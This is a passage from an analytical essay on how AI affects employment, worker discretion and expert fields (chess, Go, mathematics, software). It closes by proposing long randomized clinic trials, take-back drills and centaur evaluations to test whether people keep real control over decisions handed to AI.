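A more direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the survey answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who did not use chatbots.

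The Danish study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, even among workers who used them every day, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also declined in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause of the decline. It isn't conclusive, because firms may stop hiring beginners before they adopt AI, and a firm that adopts AI may take business from one that doesn't, so both may be affected. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when people mostly used AI as a chatbot.

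In the American data, by contrast, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and least in the states where people use it least. But states differ in many other ways, such as their mix of industries, so the Danish comparison of similar workplaces deserves more weight for the period it covers.

In Denmark, chatbots did change the work itself. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI. Where the employer encouraged or supported its use, about 17% had. About 35% of these new tasks involved reviewing the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard count such tasks as support for the theory that technology creates new work for people.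 But reviewing may give workers little agency, since a doctor who approves every report the AI produces also has a reviewing task.

### Studies from late 2026

The latest studies still disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They think 2026 may be the first year in which AI was used widely enough to affect new graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job did not change the result.

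This does not contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a warehouse is still employed, and is missing only from the count of young people in exposed jobs. Neither source records people's aims, so we can't tell from them whether she minds.

Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) describes two European reports that differ in a similar way. In one, the German ifo Institute reported in November that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8%. The institute cautions that the number of young people and the length of their education also changed.

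Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, had concluded in September that the evidence does not confirm a disproportionate effect on the young. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which people started new jobs fell from 17.9% to 15.9% among those aged 15 to 29 and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop for the older group. Eurofound used a wider age range than ifo and classified jobs by how much people actually use AI in them, so its averages could fail to show a decline confined to people in their first jobs.

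### Who keeps a say at work

People who lose a job, or never get one, can lose influence as well as income. As Brynjolfsson warned in his essay on the Turing Trap, workers whom employers do not need have little bargaining power. Payroll data can help measure this loss of influence, but they cannot show whether a doctor who still signs every report has lost influence over its contents.

Surveys that ask employees how much they decide come closer to measuring agency. *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, reports on interviews with 2,824 employees in Britain in 2024. Interviewers asked them how much influence they had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them and to what standard. The share with a high degree of discretion fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024. It had been 62% in 1992, according to WISERD's *Who's thriving,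 who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table*. Nearly two thirds of the fall since 1992 had happened by 2012, long before generative AI. The decline since 2017 was particularly sharp in caring and sales jobs, and caring is not an obvious job for chatbots to take over.

In the same survey, 74% of employees in 2024 reported that management held meetings where staff could express their views, more than ever before, but only 28% thought they had much influence over decisions affecting their work.

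AI's part in this is hard to isolate. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. He found no detectable effect of AI on whether people reported losing or gaining tasks. But in occupations exposed to AI, people who already had a say in workplace decisions were more likely to use it. A simple comparison could therefore show that AI users have more discretion than their colleagues even if AI did not increase it.

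How an employer uses AI probably matters more than whether it does. Holm and Lorenz, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Skills at Work in Denmark*, distinguished AI that gives employees information from AI that gives them orders. Henseke summarizes their result as higher skills in highly skilled jobs, but a more tightly controlled pace and less autonomy where AI directs the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites adoption figures of 90% in the United States and 79% across European countries for software that assigns tasks and monitors staff, and reports that research links such software to a loss of autonomy. Much of this software predates generative AI, so a study limited to chatbots will miss it.

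No survey yet measures directly how people and AI divide decisions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) finds no validated measure of that division at the level of the firm. The British questions have the same gap, because employees give the same answers whether they have lost discretion to a manager or to software. Interviewers could separate the two cases by asking whose decision is final when the employee and the software disagree.

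## Fields where AI has overtaken experts

Payroll records cover only the first few years of generative AI, too short a time to show what happens to experts once a machine does their central task better. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for nearly thirty years and Go players for ten, while mathematicians and programmers are just starting to.

### Chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In June 1998 Kasparov played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each man could consult a chess program and a large database of past games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov called the format "advanced chess". He recalled in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten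 Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that the match with computers ended 3–3. Because both men could use a machine to calculate tactics, Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation, and the players were left mostly with planning.

In June 2005, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters on the way (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). They were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated about 2500 or more. A player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100 games. Kasparov attributed their win to skill at directing the computers. He later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in an interview on chess24 (2017), that a weak player with a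 machine and a better process is superior, and that he was a very good chess player but not a very good operator.

In the freestyle chess events of 2005 to 2008, teams of people and programs outperformed both the best players and the best programs, which is synergy in the strict sense. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's job was usually to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed. That helps only if the person chooses better than a simple rule such as "always follow the stronger program". If two programs disagree on ten moves in a game and the stronger one is right about six, the person has to choose correctly at least seven times to add anything. If the stronger one is right about nine, the person has to get all ten right. Programs eventually became so strong that the strategy made no sense. Newer programs that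 work on different principles have made it worthwhile again to choose between programs, but a program now does the choosing.

It is hard to say when human partners stopped making chess programs stronger. In 2017 Kasparov still believed that a good enough operator helped, but he offered this as an opinion rather than a result. Analysts usually grade old games with a strong modern program, which can favor teams that used its earlier versions. One study graded freestyle teams with Rybka 3, though many of them had used Rybka, so *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* later regraded the games with Stockfish 4. But it compared freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with computers from the following five years, which biased the comparison toward the computers.

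People still play chess, but they now use computers to prepare for games. According to a ChessBase column, top players analyze openings with an engine at home and then have to remember the analysis unaided at the board. An opponent can escape this preparation by playing something unexpected, and Magnus Carlsen often aims for a playable position from which he can fight. Preparing with an engine influences players' choices, but they still make every move themselves.

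It is less clear whether ordinary players get better this way. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people for more than five years on the chess site Lichess, where anyone can ask an engine to review a finished game. Players who asked for reviews improved, but they attribute this to motivation, because keen players both seek more feedback and practice harder. After accounting for motivation, they found no average effect on learning. Stronger players used the reviews more often and benefited more from them, so the gap between strong and weak players widened. The reviews also made play less varied across the population, an effect they identified from 42 updates to the site. The result about learning depends on how well their statistical model captures motivation, which nobody observes directly.

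### Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate a player's chance of winning after the move they chose and after KataGo's best move. Each move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that gives a 57% chance when the best move would give 60% scores 97.

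The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that these moves began to come earlier. Quality rose by about 0.6 points per move for ordinary moves and about 1.1 for these novel ones, and a player makes dozens of moves in a game.

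The study's figures support a weaker claim than its title, which suggests that novelty caused the improvement. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were still about 0.1 points worse. Players had become much better at leaving known sequences, possibly because they had seen better alternatives, and Shin and colleagues leave the causal chain as an open question.

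Several results suggest that players were not just copying the program. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement in the roughly 60% of human moves that did not match KataGo's first choice. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although about 99% of games have reached a sequence with no precedent by move 21, which makes memorizing an answer practically impossible. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's choices. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games the AI played against itself, dated them just before AlphaGo, and recounted the novel human moves, the increase in novelty hardly changed.

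Other work gives imitation a larger part. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large database of professional games, reports that after 2016 players matched the AI's moves far more often in the first 50 moves, but that the increase was much smaller later in the game. It describes this as imitation, which is easier in the opening. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals and compared the months before AlphaGo's victory, the period when players could see only AlphaGo's games, and the period after October 2017, when anyone could run a strong open-source program. Players' decisions came closer to the AI's level in the last period, when they could examine how a program evaluated alternatives. This fits learning better than copying alone, since AlphaGo's moves had been available to copy since 2016.

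The tests by Shin and colleagues rule out rote memory but not more general imitation. A professional could learn the shapes the program tends to play and use them in new positions. KataGo may tend to play the same shapes, in which case it would score those moves highly. Whether this is imitation or understanding, the player has to recognize without help where an idea applies, which a doctor who accepts a program's draft report does not do.

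More recent evidence suggests that professional Go players have learned to enter complex positions that they still handle less well than engines do. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension", roughly how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension was stable until 2007, began rising in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, around the time that earlier programs became respectable, so AlphaGo cannot be its only cause. Modern professionals now sustain nearly as much tension as strong engines do, but in balanced positions their error rate climbs steadily through the middle of the game, while the engines' stays low.

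Cerioli and colleagues also cite research in which players exposed to AI converged on fewer patterns. This can be consistent with the finding about novelty, because players can combine the same few local patterns into whole-board sequences that nobody has played before.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Go professionals had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing only against itself, and teach it to people. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, kept those that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and discarded any that another AI could not learn from examples.

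Four grandmasters took part in the test, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each attempted puzzles that illustrated three or four of the ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
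|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, though one of them improved by only a single puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets without seeing the solutions, so part of the gain could come from easier puzzles or from practice with the format. Still, four of the best players in the world could follow ideas that went against their training. In one position, AlphaZero gained space by pushing a pawn that was sheltering its own king. A grandmaster called the plan "not natural" but could explain why it worked.

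The players kept their own judgment, which lowered their scores. In the last round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. For one idea, a player found the right move in the first round and the wrong one in the last. The study also took a lot of specialist work to teach a few ideas to players who were unusually able to learn them.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had far less time to adapt. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, but had found a new result about a related question. In its write-up, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then examined it and worked out how it related to earlier research. People had posed the problem,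 and they understood the answer before the company announced it.

By October people did much less for each result. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems, most of which other people had thought worth asking, but having someone else type the prompts would presumably have changed very little. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, and somebody has to read the arguments in the rest.

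The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later and involved more guidance. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. He replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

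Nobody else can tell how much his guidance mattered. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, points out that he has not published his prompts or the amount of computing he used. A person-swap test, in which other number theorists or someone who knows no number theory direct the same model, could show how much his guidance mattered. His account is good evidence that he influenced the route to the proof, but weaker evidence that the proof depended on him. He also works for the company that sells Claude.

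The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean checks that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, set out the five theorems as they appear in the code and explained why they mean what mathematicians take them to mean. He then ran four machine checks, which found no errors. People therefore need to check only a few statements and the reliability of the checking software, rather than the whole argument. This is much less work, and probably a safer way to establish correctness than having experts read a long paper.

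Mathematicians' understanding of the proof has not kept up. Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted that the proof was true but said he did not understand it yet. Alpöge did not publish a machine-written draft in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, because he considered it unreadable. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A shorter version of the code, about 76,000 lines long, appeared within five days and also passed Rubinstein's checks, so the argument may soon become easier to follow. One mathematician, Alessandro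 Maria Masullo, has been working on a separate proof without AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a 940-page manuscript that is, by Masullo's own account, far from ready.

Mathematical knowledge has grown enormously, but many people entering the field don't feel they have benefited. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts, so the figure might be higher now. But the survey reached fewer than five people per institution on average, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. It also measured expectations, and some who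 expect to leave will stay.

### Software and AI research

Programmers have moved from writing code to supervising it faster than any other group here. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing reported that Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's October 2026 account of the filing adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

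The 45-fold increase helps explain why Anthropic's staff have trouble keeping up with their agents. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take 15 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. The increase is a poor measure of what the company gained, because more code is not necessarily better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its original length without losing its main result.

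In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a capable Claude. Like the figure for code, this share doesn't show who chose the questions or whether people could have told a bad result from a good one. The company gains speed, while its engineers may gain more interesting work or lose the practice that makes them good reviewers, as some people did in the trials that took AI away. Neither figure shows which of these is happening to the engineers.

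### Why people still play

People kept playing chess and Go after machines surpassed them, and the best players improved. This may not carry over to other fields, because the rules of competition forbid players to consult a program during a game, and spectators want to see people play. A grandmaster's job is to be a person who plays well, so a stronger machine cannot take it. Medicine and software have no such audience. Patients mostly want a correct diagnosis and companies mostly want software that works, so they have little reason to insist on a human if a machine provides these better or more cheaply.

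A law that requires a doctor's signature works somewhat like the rules of chess, but it protects only her job. The rules of chess also leave the decisions to the player, who has to choose each move alone at the board. To leave medical decisions to doctors in the same way, a hospital would have to forbid them to use the program while they decide, which would do patients some harm.

The four fields also have unusually clear standards of success. A game ends in a win or a loss, Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and programmers can run tests, so nobody needs an expert to settle what counts as a good result. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this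 ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Judges sentencing offenders and families choosing treatments have no such clear test of success, so AI may overtake people more slowly in these decisions, or people may disagree about whether it has.

The speed of these changes is also an unreliable guide to what other professions should expect. In chess, human partners stayed useful for at least a decade after Deep Blue, but in mathematics only three months separated Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis from the proof. Nor can these fields show how often AI overtakes experts, because it did so in all of them.

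Mathematics is a closer parallel to ordinary work than the games are, because no rule bars machines from proving theorems and few people watch mathematicians work. Mathematicians can argue that their aim was always human understanding, so a proof that nobody follows leaves most of the job undone. Their jobs then depend on whether universities and governments will pay for that understanding once machines can prove theorems cheaply.

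## How a trial could tell the visions apart

The histories of chess, Go and mathematics show what happened to experts after AI overtook them, but not how the same experts would have fared if AI had been used differently. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning organizations to different ways of using AI and following them for years. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, recommends long studies in workplaces.

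### Four arms

Suppose researchers recruit skin clinics and randomly assign each one to an arrangement, or arm, for deciding who needs a biopsy.

- In the no-AI arm, doctors read the photographs by themselves.
- In the advice arm, the AI gives its opinion and a doctor decides.
- In the veto arm, the AI's decision takes effect unless a doctor stops it within a day.
- In the AI-alone arm, the AI decides and the doctors spend their time on other work.

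The no-AI, advice and AI-alone clinics compare doctors alone, doctors working with AI, and AI alone. The veto clinics show whether doctors still influence results when the AI's decision is the default.

One experiment has covered much of this range for a single task. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at checking whether published social science findings could be reproduced. The AI-assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but did not outperform the human-only teams.

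The AI-alone arm is the hardest to get permission for. Researchers could run it where a regulator waives the law, as Utah did for prescriptions, or choose a task with lower stakes. They could also run the AI in the background at every clinic and record what it would have decided. That would measure how well the AI does alone, but not how doctors change once nobody needs their judgment.

### Four measures

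Each vision predicts a different combination of results, so researchers need several measures from the same clinics.

| Measure | How researchers would take it |
|---|---|
| Quality of results | They count unnecessary biopsies and search patients' later records for missed cancers |
| Unaided ability | Once a year, doctors in all four arms read new photographs without AI |
| Effect of overrides | They compare final decisions with the AI's own, and plant errors to see whether doctors notice |
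| Later endorsement | After a year, they tell patients and doctors who or what made a decision and ask whether they stand by it |

The test of unaided ability has to include harmless lesions, because otherwise a doctor could get a perfect score by sending everyone for a biopsy. It also has to be large. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that in a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, a team that really catches half of all errors could appear to catch anything from about 31% to 69%, so researchers would have to pool the results of many doctors.

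Endorsement is the least reliable measure, since the AI may have changed the values by which people judge it. Researchers could ask doctors and patients, at the start and every year after, how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to avoid one missed cancer. They could also ask people from the no-AI clinics to judge decisions from the other arms. If only people from the AI clinics approve of the AI's decisions, it has probably changed their standards, though not necessarily for the worse.

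### Years of changing AI

A trial of a few months could miss the most important effects. Among the Chinese pupils who started using AI for homework, the full loss in exam scores appeared only after about two years. Five years would be a reasonable length, but no clinic would want to use the same AI for that long.

Unplanned updates can spoil much shorter studies. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update that the research team could not reverse. If every participant gets an update at the same time, the comparison between arms stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system.

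The trial could therefore install a new version in all the AI arms every six months, on the same day. To separate the AI's progress from changes in the doctors, a few clinics could keep the first version throughout, as in the experiments that stop a machine from learning. The AI company would have to agree to keep the old version running.

The no-AI arm is also hard to maintain. The evaluation group METR (2026) paid 57 experienced software developers $50 an hour and decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers from an earlier study and 4% less for new recruits. Either difference could be due to chance, and METR thinks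 both are probably too low because the study missed the keenest AI users and the tasks best suited to AI.

Assigning whole clinics to use AI or work without it would stop doctors from choosing which cases to submit, but a clinic could still leave the trial when its competitors adopt AI. To keep the no-AI clinics enrolled, researchers could pay them and promise them the AI at the end. Staff in these clinics might also consult a chatbot on their own phones. To deal with this, experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty in which people can admit breaking the rules without penalty.

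### How many firms

The trial has to assign whole organizations to each arm, because organizations compete with each other. A clinic that keeps its doctors in charge may lose patients to a cheaper one, and an experiment on individual doctors can't show that. Colleagues also copy each other's habits, so two arms inside one clinic would become more alike.

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in unaided ability between two arms. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 12 cases in 100, that is a difference of 3.6 cases. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists, which is the power. The number of people each arm needs is then

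n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 174

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula doubles the result because chance affects the averages of both arms. Halving the difference to 0.15 would quadruple the number of people needed.

The formula assumes people's scores are independent, but colleagues tend to score alike because they share managers, training and patients. The intra-firm correlation measures this likeness, and a value of 0.1 means 10% of the variation in scores lies between firms. At that value, with 20 people per firm, the trial needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many people, or about 505 per arm. That requires 26 firms per arm, or 104 across all four arms.

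| Intra-firm correlation | People tested per firm | People per arm | Firms per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 505 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 339 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 207 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 3,637 | 19 |

*Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) uses the same three correlations in its simulations. The last row shows that testing ten times as many people at each firm reduces the number of firms needed per arm by only seven.

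These are minimum figures. Four arms allow six pairwise comparisons, which makes a false positive more likely. Correcting for this with a stricter significance level raises the number to about 40 firms per arm. Some firms will also drop out over five years.

A trial with many participants may have assigned only a few groups. The Turkish trial of a plain chatbot and a tutor covered 839 pupils, but it assigned whole classes to each arm. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a reanalysis, found that 6 of the 13 classes with the plain chatbot had teachers who taught no class in another arm. In those classes, the chatbot's effect could not be separated from the teacher's.

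Outcomes such as a firm's survival or growth give only one number per firm, so detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 174 firms per arm, or nearly 700 in total. That is ambitious but not absurd, since *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment on 515 startups. All of them received AI tools and training, and a random group also studied how other firms had reorganized their work around AI (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). That group earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, while its demand for labor did not change. The program lasted only ten weeks, so it could not show what happens to people's skills or influence.

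### Economies, cultures and states

Gradual disempowerment is largely a claim about economies, cultures and states, which nobody can randomly assign to a trial arm. A clinic that regrets choosing to use AI alone can hire doctors who have kept up their skills at other clinics, but it could not do so if every clinic in the country had made the same choice.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers, gain skill by practicing and lose it by relying on AI. In this model, a temporary benefit, such as a period of low prices, can leave the whole population dependent on AI after prices return to normal. Two populations with the same average skill and rate of AI use can also end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are the ones using AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human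 Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds two stable outcomes, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with heavy AI use and low skill. Neither model proves that real economies behave this way, but researchers should record how skill is spread among people as well as the average.

Firms in one market also affect each other. If an AI-alone clinic takes patients from a no-AI clinic across the street, those patients count as a gain for one and a loss for the other. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns to each arm of the trial.

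For larger units, researchers can use staggered adoption. Gan and Gan propose giving teams an AI checking tool in random order, comparing those that have it with those still waiting, and then removing it for tests. Many companies already introduce products in stages. But no comparison group remains once the last team has the tool, so the method is poor at measuring effects that take many years to appear.

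As another substitute, researchers could compare how exam results change in regions with different AI policies. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. However, the districts chose their policies for reasons that may also affect results, and pupils in New York can still use AI at home. Comparing countries is harder still, because there are few of them and they copy one another's policies.

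### Take-back drills

The visions of delegation and disempowerment differ on whether people could still take back the decisions they hand to AI. An institution can test this by taking some decisions back temporarily. In a take-back drill, doctors at a clinic where AI alone reads patients' photographs would read them for a week, while the AI ran in the background to catch dangerous mistakes. Researchers would record how many patients the clinic could still see, how many errors its doctors made, and whether its managers agreed to the drill at all. A council that lets AI rank housing applicants could have its staff rank them for a month.

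Nuclear power and aviation already have rules of this kind. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active license. An operator who falls short needs 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days to fly passengers. Encouraging practice without measuring it achieves less. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so.

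British financial firms must also show that their important services would survive severe disruption. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this duty covers AI systems, but that many firms probably overlook them because separate departments handle AI and resilience. A bank could meet the duty by switching to another company's AI, so a regulator that wanted to test people's abilities would have to rule that out.

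Drills matter most when the AI is very good. Gan and Gan calculate an example in which an organization with an excellent AI checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails, because the organization has stopped maintaining its staff's skills. An organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% and then 75.0%. Retraining after the failure comes too late. If people lose 10% of their ability each month and new training takes four months to take effect, the organization has to start with 1 / 0.9³ = 1.37 times the ability it needs.

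People may have to practice without AI frequently. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), one AI-free workday a week raised people's ability from 0.159 to 0.305, still below the 0.5 that the model treats as resilient. Frequent drills complicate the trial because they preserve the ability they measure. Researchers could hold drills every year in half the clinics and only at the end in the rest.

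### Centaur evaluations

Developers decide what to build long before a five-year trial ends, and they rely mostly on benchmarks that test AI without people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and are scored as a pair. They expect these scores to steer developers toward building AI that helps people instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue for the same change in a different paper, also titled *Position*.

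Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes an evaluation method that requires specifying who the people are, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The score is Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes. Suppose a person working for an hour scores 50, the AI alone scores 70, and the two together score 80. The AI adds 30 points to the person's score, and the person adds 10 to the AI's. If ten more minutes of the person's time raise the joint score to 81, each extra minute adds an average of 0.1 points.

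*CentaurEval*, a coding benchmark, tested 45 people and five AI models on tasks designed so that neither side could do well alone. The models alone passed 0.67% of the time and the people alone 18.89%. Because the tasks were built to reward cooperation, the results do not show how common such tasks are in ordinary work, and a stronger model may later solve them unaided.

The usual objection to such a trial is its cost. The Stanford page acknowledges that studies with people are expensive and hard to reproduce. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun a human study when a new model appears, because they have to recruit new participants. The choice of participants also affects the ranking, since an AI that adds nothing to an expert may help a beginner a lot. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a similar point in their reply to Brynjolfsson.

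A larger weakness, for anyone concerned with agency, is that the score measures only performance. Reporting how much the person adds to the AI's performance helps, but that figure may fall to zero or below as AI improves, and developers could then cite it as a reason to remove the person.

### Results that expire

The AI in a five-year trial will be obsolete before the trial ends. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that a successful trial is evidence only for the combination of AI, people and workflow that it tested.

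The objection is sound for scores. If the AI judges 92 lesions in 100 correctly in the first year and 98 in the fifth, the early gap between the advice and AI-alone clinics is a poor guide to the later one. Findings about people may last longer, because doctors who stop reading photographs lose practice whichever program replaces them. Researchers can use the scheduled updates to check this. If doctors' unaided ability falls at a similar rate under ten successive versions, it will probably fall under the next. This prediction could still fail if AI took on a different role, such as setting the clinic's aims, and a trial of today's systems would be weak evidence about superintelligence.

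### A moral question

Some people think that deciding for oneself is worth having even when a machine would decide better. A trial can measure how many more cancers are missed because doctors have a say, and whether doctors actually have one, but it can't prove this view wrong or determine how many missed cancers a doctor's say is worth. Someone who favors the veto arm because it keeps doctors in charge would have reason to reject it if doctors caught only one planted error in twenty. Someone who accepts a handover only if people can reverse it needs to know the results of the drills.

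The trial's design also involves moral choices. To give each clinic a single score, researchers have to decide how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. They could ask patients to weigh these two harms beforehand, and publish the results under several weightings so that readers can apply their own.

### Trials planned or under way

No announced trial has all four arms, and most of the research is in schools. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of AI in education that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review.

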